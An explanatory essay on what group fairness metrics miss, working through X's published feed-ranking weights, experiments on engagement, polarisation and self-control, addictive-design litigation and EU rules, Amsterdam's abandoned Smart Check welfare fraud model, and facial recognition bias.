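On 13 August 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the working code for its "For You" feed, including the weights that help decide which posts come first. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), describes the process. Each time a user opens the feed, the software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches for others from accounts they don't. It cuts millions of candidates down to a small selection. A transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. *X algorithm*, a description that accompanies the code, calls the final score a weighted combination of these predictions:

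score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(click) + …

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending it privately | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
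| Reporting the post | −234 |

The model also predicts whether a user will linger on a post and for how long, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The published weight for time spent is only 0.004, but it isn't comparable with the other weights if it multiplies a number of seconds rather than a probability.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 5% chance of clicking on it. Ignoring time, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.095. A post that insults the user's political party might have a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply, a 15% chance of a click and a 0.02% chance of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.047 = 0.233, so it ranks above the photo even though the user is less likely to like it. X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, but the insulting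 post would still rank higher. Without that reduction, it would rank below the photo only if the chance of a report reached about 1 in 1,300.

Some people concluded from the large negative weights that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers corrected this in a note the next day. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not actual reports. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight on reports would have no effect.

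X often changes these weights. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* describes a 2023 version in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. In August 2026, a reply was worth only five. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported another change by October. The choice of weights can have large effects. According to a 2021 Washington Post investigation, Facebook once counted an "angry" reaction as five likes. It cut that weight to zero in 2020 after its own researchers linked angry reactions to misinformation.

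The feed's target variable is engagement, adjusted for signs of annoyance. Its action is to put some posts where the user will see them. The company's goal is usually to sell advertising, which is easier when people spend more time on the platform. The feed's users include many teenagers. The feed can show users posts that make them angry even if nobody intends to anger them.

### What fairness metrics measure in a feed

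A feed affects the people who read it, the people who post on it and the people who might see its advertisements. Group fairness means something different for each.

For readers, group fairness usually means that the predictions are equally good for every group. One common measure is how often the model scores a post that a user engaged with above one that the same user ignored. Random guessing would get 50%, and a perfect model 100%. If the model gets 80% for men and 70% for women, women's feeds suit their behaviour less well. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand et al., 2018) found differences of this kind between users of different ages and sexes in film and music recommenders. But for an engagement feed, equally good predictions mean that the company is equally good at working out what will keep men and women engaged. Whether that is good for them depends on what the company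 does with the predictions.

For people who post, fairness concerns exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, show how a ranking can turn small differences in relevance into large differences in exposure. In their example, a website ranks six job applicants by relevance. Three men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and three women score 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. If the attention paid to position j is 1/log₂(1 + j), the men get an average of 0.71 and the women 0.39, so a gap of 0.03 in average relevance becomes a gap of 0.32 in attention. One remedy is to vary the order between visits so that each group's exposure is proportional to its relevance.

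Exposure tests can reveal important imbalances in a feed. Huszár and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used an experiment in which Twitter had kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranked feed boosted politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left. Equalising the boost would fix this imbalance, but the feed could still show everyone more hostile politics than they want.

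Testing a feed for differences by sex or race requires data that platforms may not have. X's code includes a step that guesses each user's gender and gives the guess a confidence score, according to *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*. An auditor could use such guesses to compare groups, although wrong guesses would make any difference between them harder to measure.

### Even delivery of advertisements

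The most developed fairness metric in social media applies to advertisements. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements on Facebook and aimed them at the same audience with the same budget. The people who saw the advertisements for lumber industry jobs were nevertheless 90% male and 72% white, while those who saw the ones for supermarket cashiers were 85% female. Facebook was predicting who would respond to each advertisement and showing it to them.

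In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a US Department of Justice lawsuit over housing advertisements, and in January 2023 it introduced the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system estimates the mix of sexes and races among them and compares it with the mix among everyone eligible to see the advertisement. If half the eligible audience are women but 60% of the views come from women, the variance is 10 percentage points. The system then adjusts Meta's bids in the auctions that decide which advertisement each person sees, so that more of the later views go to groups that have had too few. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance to 10 points or less for sex in 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements and for race in 81%.

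This is close to demographic parity, except that the outcome compared is seeing an advertisement rather than being flagged. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real advertisements and found that it reduced variance. It also found that the settlement counts views rather than people. Suppose Meta shows an advertisement ten times each to 50 women and once each to 500 men. Each sex accounts for 500 views, so if the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the variance is zero even though ten times as many men have seen the advertisement.

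The evaluation also found that the settlement permits levelling down, because Meta can shrink the gap by showing housing advertisements to fewer people. In the tests, the system raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The evaluation's own method reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so both the extra cost and the loss of reach were avoidable.

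Showing housing advertisements evenly across groups matters because someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat cannot rent it. But the metric measures only how the advertisements are distributed, so Meta could deliver every one evenly while keeping people on their phones an hour longer than they wanted.

### An invented feed that passes every test

Suppose a company trains a new feed to maximise the time people spend on it and shows it to 1,000 women and 1,000 men. All the figures in this example are invented.

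| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily use with the old feed | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 0 |
| Average daily use with the new feed | 70 minutes | 70 minutes | 0 |
| Users who would rather use it less | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| How often the model ranks the more engaging post first | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Average daily views of each creator's posts | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Share of the eligible audience that sees a job advertisement | 20% | 20% | 0 |

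An auditor who checked prediction quality, exposure and advertising for gaps between groups would find nothing wrong. Adding time spent and regret to the audit would not change the result, because those gaps are also zero. Yet the average user now spends an extra half hour a day on the feed, about 180 hours a year, and 900 of the 2,000 users would rather use it less.

If women's use had stayed at 40 minutes, the audit would have found a 30-minute gap. The company could have closed it by levelling down, which here means making the feed more absorbing for women.

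The 45% figure does not prove that the new feed is bad. Perhaps just as many people wanted to cut down when they used the feed for 40 minutes, in which case the ranking did not cause their dissatisfaction. People also say they would like to watch less television, though some of them would miss it. To get evidence about the task that the gaps do not provide, the company could keep a random sample of users on the old feed and ask users of both feeds the same question. It could also use an absolute welfare measure to count the lost time as a harm.

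### Experiments on ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's feed selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect each user's top ten posts from the ranked feed and ten from a chronological feed of accounts the user followed. Users then rated the posts without being told which feed each came from. Among the political posts, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Users said that the ranked posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

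Users also liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, though across all topics they slightly preferred what the ranking chose. Engagement is therefore of some use as a guide to what people want, but it is a poor guide to the political posts they want. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted, this reduced anger and hostility but also showed people more posts from their own political side.

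A more recent study of 715 X users reached a similar conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the users answered a survey based on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each user's For You and Following feeds against the same values, and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. They attribute this to people replying to posts that offend them, which X counts as interest. This study did not change anyone's feed, so it cannot show how seeing such posts affects people.

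An experiment can measure whether a feed makes its users more hostile to political opponents, which group fairness metrics do not measure. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer than a comparison group whose feeds did not change, and those who saw more became about two and a half points colder. Piccardi and colleagues note that such feelings took roughly three years to shift by two points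 in the United States. Because the experiment lasted only ten days, it is not known whether the effect would last or grow.

Ranking hostile posts higher made Democrats and Republicans colder towards each other, with no detectable difference between the parties. That makes the result more convincing, but it also means that a fairness test comparing the two parties would find no gap.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment that switched the whole ranking on or off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more and adopted more conservative views on some questions, such as which policies mattered most and whether the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were acceptable. Moving in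 the other direction had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off. Neither change affected how people felt about the opposing party.

### Experiments on self-control

People can spend more time on something because they like it or because they find it hard to stop. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who proved the impossibility result for risk scores, later modelled this difference in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which wants the next post immediately, and a reflective side, which decides whether to open the app. The platform sees only how long people stay. Depending on the kind of content, longer visits mean either that the user is getting more value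 or that the impulsive side has taken over, and a platform that maximises time cannot tell which.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure how much use comes from the second cause, self-control problems. For *Digital Addiction*, they installed an app on the phones of about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube for three weeks. These participants still used them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others got a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no financial reason to use it. It reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a tool. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, but this estimate, unlike the measured 22-minute reduction, depends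 on the assumptions of their economic model.

Some people also appear to use platforms they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks, and made some of the offers real so that the students had a reason to answer honestly. They wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have other students leave TikTok with them, and $10 for Instagram. Many students apparently stay because they would miss out if they left alone.

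These two studies concern whole platforms, not just how they rank posts. An app with a chronological feed could also be habit-forming, and students might still fear missing out on it. But the studies do weaken the inference that an app is good for people because they keep using it, which companies make when they treat engagement as a measure of value.

### Is maximising engagement an acceptable task?

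One objection is that the task is manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. An engagement feed can fit this definition without anyone planning it. If people find it hard to look away from insults, a model trained on their behaviour will learn to show them insults. Defenders can answer that newspapers also use headlines to get attention, and that the influence is not hidden when a company publishes its weights. The newspaper comparison is limited because an editor writes one headline for everyone, while a feed tests what works on each reader. Publishing the weights is better than keeping them secret, but few users will read them.

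The objection about self-control is easier to support, because it doesn't depend on what counts as manipulation. If a tenth of a feed's users want to stop and can't, the company is profiting from their failure to stop. Their complaint doesn't depend on how other users fare, but it is weaker for someone who wastes ten minutes a day than for someone who loses sleep every night.

Critics consider the effects on minors more serious because children have less self-control and cannot consent as adults can. The evidence suggests that these effects vary a great deal from child to child. Beyens and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent*, repeatedly asked 63 Dutch teenagers how they felt and whether they had used social media. After browsing, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. On average, browsing would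 appear harmless or slightly pleasant. But 63 teenagers are too few to generalise from, and feelings over a few hours may not predict depression over several years.

The objection about public debate concerns people who may never use the feed. If ranking rewards insults, politicians and journalists have a reason to write more of them, which affects public debate for everyone. This would be hard to detect in an experiment that changes only some users' feeds, because those feeds would still draw on posts written for the ranked feed.

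The main defence of these feeds is that adults are entitled to choose how they spend their time. X's users can switch to a feed of accounts they follow, and Milli's participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall. Chronological feeds are also not obviously better. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave chronological feeds to a random selection of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months around the 2020 American election. Compared with people who kept the usual ranking, these users spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

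Experiments in which people left the platforms entirely also found small effects. Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 people to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and others for one. The six-week break improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, and had almost no effect on polarisation. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, so these are small changes. In a 2018 experiment, four weeks without Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

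These results are good evidence that engagement ranking does not make most adults miserable or extreme within a few weeks, but weaker evidence that it does no harm. The experiments included only adults, and Meta was temporarily suppressing misinformation around the 2020 election, which may have made its ranking look better than it normally is. Gauthier and colleagues' result also suggests that the ranked feed may already have changed whom people follow, in which case switching it off for three months would not undo its influence. A small average effect can also include large harms to a few people.

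The case against the task therefore depends on which version a company runs. For adults, a feed is not obviously wrong if it counts replies and clicks, lets users turn the ranking off and responds when they ask for less of something. Maximising the time that 13-year-olds spend watching is much harder to defend, because the defence relies on free and informed choice, which children can't give.

### Court cases and European action

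American courts have begun to hear claims that platforms are addictive by design. In the first case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

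The second trial was due to test the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who say that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts endlessly, gave them compulsive habits. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with them in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026), and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled during jury selection in early November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Thousands of similar lawsuits remain. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

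State governments have obtained much larger sums. In August Meta settled claims by 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal reports that by October its settlements with states and territories were worth up to $18 billion. Separately, a New Mexico court ordered the company to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026).

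The jury's verdict is some evidence that a platform's design can harm a particular user, but a single case cannot show how common such harm is. Settlements are weaker evidence still, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing. The legal basis of the claims is more informative. To prove negligence, the young woman had to show that the companies were careless and that this harmed her. She did not have to show that they treated women worse than men, and treating both alike would not have been a defence.

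The European Union has acted mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because its infinite scroll can push people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July. Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports that the Commission was particularly concerned about children and vulnerable adults.

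Infinite scroll and autoplay are interface features that a company could remove without changing how it ranks posts. In November, the Commission turned to the ranking and told TikTok to change its For You feed because the recommendations risked drawing children and vulnerable users towards harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok rejected these findings as well.

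New European legislation may go further. Two recent proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. The Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. It is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it by 12 November, when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog published *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

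Despite its name, the proposal is not about fairness between groups. The Commission estimates that it would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) cites this estimate in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She welcomes parts of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The research on self-control partly supports her objection, because people who find it hard to stop may also fail to use an off switch. But the limit-setting tool in *Digital Addiction* helped people who chose to use it, so a switch would probably do some good.

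### When harm to minors or heavy users would show

A feed's records usually contain each user's group and their predicted and actual engagement. If a teenager watches videos until 3 a.m., the records show a series of accurate predictions. Heavy users also give the model more data, so its predictions are probably most accurate for them. A test of prediction quality could easily identify heavy users as the group the feed serves best.

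A group metric can therefore detect concentrated harm only if the auditor measures the harm itself. Suppose the auditor asks users whether the feed regularly makes them lose sleep, and 30% of heavy users and 2% of other users say yes. In this example, heavy users make up 10% of all users. They are equally common among women and men but more common among minors, who also make up 10% of users.

| Comparison | Share who are heavy users | Share losing sleep | Gap |
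|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 10% and 10% | 4.8% and 4.8% | 0 |
| Minors and adults | 28% and 8% | 9.8% and 4.2% | 5.6 points |
| Heavy users and others | 100% and 0% | 30% and 2% | 28 points |

Whether this harm is visible depends on which groups are compared. Many audits test only for sex and race, and would miss it. Discrimination law is not a reliable guide to which groups to test, because heavy use is not a protected characteristic. Britain's Equality Act does list age, but its rules against age discrimination in services do not protect anyone under 18.

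Testing by age also depends on knowing users' ages. S.J. and K.D.B. say they used the platforms other than YouTube from about age nine, although most large platforms officially require users to be at least 13. Suppose half the minors in the table, including all the heavy users among them, had registered as adults. Only 2% of the remaining registered minors would be losing sleep, compared with 4.9% of registered adults. In the audit, the feed would wrongly appear safer for children than for adults.

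Comparing heavy users with others avoids this problem but creates another, because the feed helps determine who becomes a heavy user. Some people may also use it at night because they already sleep badly. To find out how much of the 28-point gap the ranking causes, the company would have to randomly assign people to different feeds and compare how many lose sleep.

If a feed keeps a larger share of minors than adults awake, that would be a good reason to investigate. But closing the gap would be the wrong aim, because the company could do so by keeping more adults awake.

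## Welfare fraud detection and facial recognition

People can't easily avoid a fraud check when they need benefits, or a police camera on their street. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a welfare fraud detection algorithm, Smart Check, that was fair to different groups. Some critics objected to the algorithm's errors, and others thought the city should not build it at all.

### What Smart Check was for

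When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send a suspicious application to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing.

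The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They projected this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive benefits in error may have to pay them back.

Amsterdam's developers also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in those benefits and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over the affair in 2021. The developers therefore left out gender, nationality and age, as well as details such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity. The final model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims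 and number of registered addresses. The developers also chose a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". Such an application was not necessarily fraudulent, because honest people also make mistakes on forms. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If staff had wrongly judged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same.

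### Choosing which errors to equalise

Amsterdam decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. It measured this by the number of people the model wrongly flagged in a group, divided by everyone in that group. Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share. It differs from the false positive rate, which counts only the people whose applications did not need investigating:

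false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same model. The city gave its code and test results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which calculated both measures for the original version of Smart Check.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
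| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, by about 30% on the city's measure and about 70% on the false positive rate. But the model's flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants.

These figures imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, both far above the roughly 7% of people caseworkers usually flagged. With those base rates, equalising the city's measure at 16% would leave false positive rates of about 30% and 40% for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants respectively. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would still be about a third more likely than Dutch applicants to face an investigation.

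The city chose its measure because it was concerned about the harm needless investigations cause, and it thought the share of wrong flags reflected the model's efficiency more than that harm. Someone concerned with the total burden on a community may prefer the city's measure, but the false positive rate should be preferred for judging the risk to each honest applicant. Anyone using either measure assumes that the city will investigate people the model flags.

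### Testing, reweighting and the pilot

The team tested the first model in May 2022 and found that it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

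To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past application counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among applications that had not needed it, they did the reverse. This made non-Western nationality, and anything associated with it, a weaker predictor that an application needed investigation.

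After the change, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected given the conflict between fairness criteria. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The developers had not tried to correct for parenthood, and the city later said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

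The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The bias had also reversed. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, so the model predicted far more problems than there were among ordinary applicants. Raising the score at which it flagged people would have reduced the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal in bias harder to explain.

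Some of the reversal may have been due to chance, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 16% of women and 13% of men, that would be 128 women and 104 men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. On the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive. It also describes the pilot as more successful than Lighthouse Reports does, with fewer false positives and better performance than the old method. Lighthouse Reports published its data and calculations, so its version is easier to check, but it depended on the city to run the tests.

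In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that contained enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have preferred about another year of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimates it spent around €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

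### The Participation Council's objection

In March 2022, long before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". This was two months before the test that revealed the bias against migrants and men. The council considered it disproportionate to use an algorithm on everyone who applied, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

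One of the council's complaints was about discrimination. It objected to treating a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, and the developers removed age and some other variables. This did not address the council's complaints that the city was intruding on people's privacy to find a small number of irregularities, and that the public had too little control over how the city used algorithms. The developers could not meet the council's main demand without abandoning the project.

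Officials also appealed to proportionality. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, argues that a more accurate model would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. It adds that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 70 applications have something wrong with them. A model that found the same 30 by flagging 50 people would spare 20 an investigation.

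Officials compared Smart Check with the caseworkers, who already screened every application and often suspected the wrong people, while the council compared it with not using such a system. The officials' argument was reasonable as long as Smart Check worked better than the caseworkers, but the pilot gave little sign that it did. Even if it had worked, analysing 1,000 people's data to find 30 irregular applications would have needed a justification, as would the existing checks.

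Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also opposed the project. He said the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend, but had continued with something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued, among other things, that the city should not use data on people's past to judge behaviour it cannot predict. This objection applies to many predictive systems, but less clearly to Smart Check, which estimated whether an application was incorrect when the person submitted it. His objection that the city had not shown the algorithm to be necessary is stronger, given the pilot's results.

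De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system might use much of the same data, and it could also overlook some groups more than others. But people it flagged correctly would be offered money, and those it flagged by mistake would receive little more than an unnecessary letter.

### What stopped the project

In Amsterdam, tests for bias led the developers to change the model, revealed that caseworkers were biased too, and contributed to the decision to stop the project. The Participation Council's letter had come 20 months earlier but did not stop it.

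The tests had also helped to keep the project going. After the reweighting, de Koning took the improved results as permission to proceed: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." If the pilot had produced equal error rates, the city might well have continued, even though the council's objection would have been just as strong.

More direct forms of review did not stop the pilot either. The register lists completed assessments of data protection, human rights and ethics. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte approved the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, said councillors learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified.

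Amsterdam kept looking for welfare fraud after it stopped Smart Check. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision with consequences. He was right that the city's reason for rejecting the algorithm was also a reason to change how caseworkers worked. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times.

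### What benefit recipients think of AI decisions

De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council for it ever to support Smart Check. Research on other welfare systems suggests officials should be cautious about dismissing such opposition, because people who don't claim benefits tend to misjudge what claimants want.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In the first of three studies, American participants imagined that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a benefit claim, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject between 5% and 30% more claims. Participants rated their preference for each combination of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely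 the AI).

On average, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, but claimants' ratings were about six points lower than other people's. Some participants had to predict the other group's answers, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points.

The second study asked 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and paid claimants and non-claimants for accurate guesses about each other. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness, by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Telling people that they could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, participants still slightly preferred the public servant.

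In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared about accuracy roughly as much as non-claimants did but gave only about half as much weight to speed. A government that relied on a survey of the whole population could therefore design a system that sacrifices more accuracy for speed than claimants would want.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) presents Smart Check as an example of the problem this research addresses. The connection is loose, because the participants considered how quickly and accurately a government decides claims, not whether it should investigate people for fraud. The differences between the groups were also modest, and people can dislike a system that is acceptable. But the results are a good reason to ask claimants directly, since other people could not guess claimants' views correctly even when offered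 a financial reward.

### Gender Shades and later tests

Facial recognition has the same two kinds of critic. The best-known evidence of bias comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Publishing these results seems to have pressured companies to improve. A follow-up audit found that error rates for Black women had fallen, although Amazon's program still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, according to Harvard University's account of racial discrimination in facial recognition.

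The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that recognise who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their gender. In 2019 it reported that false positive rates, or how often programs wrongly matched photographs of two different people, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, or how often programs failed to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than three. The most accurate programs made far fewer errors of both kinds.

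*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in NIST's September results even as new programs took the lead. Tests of the program that searches Britain's Police National Database found large gaps in false positives between races and between Black men and Black women. *Urgent clarity sought over racial bias in UK police facial recognition technology* gives a rate of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At those rates, if police searched for 1,000 people from each group who were not in the database, they would get someone else's photograph in about four searches for Black men and about 99 for Black women.

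Other programs come much closer to parity. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a replacement for the database's program found settings at which the replacement was highly accurate and its performance did not vary significantly between groups. According to another Home Office summary published the same day, police use the existing program for about 25,000 searches a month, comparing photographs of suspects with some 19 million custody pictures. Police took these pictures when they detained people, so some will show people who were never convicted. Replacing the program would not settle whether police should search those people's pictures.

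### Whether a mistreated group benefits from accuracy

The usual response to *Gender Shades* was to call for programs that recognise dark-skinned people as reliably as everyone else. Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, had already argued against this. Hassein is a software developer who wants to abolish police and prisons. He supported removing bias from software in the abstract, but asked "whose interests would truly be served" by systems that could reliably identify Black people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

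1. The police and other powerful institutions will control most important uses of facial recognition.
2. These institutions mistreat Black people.
3. Recognising Black faces more reliably would help them do so.
4. So Black people have no reason to support making the technology better at recognising them.

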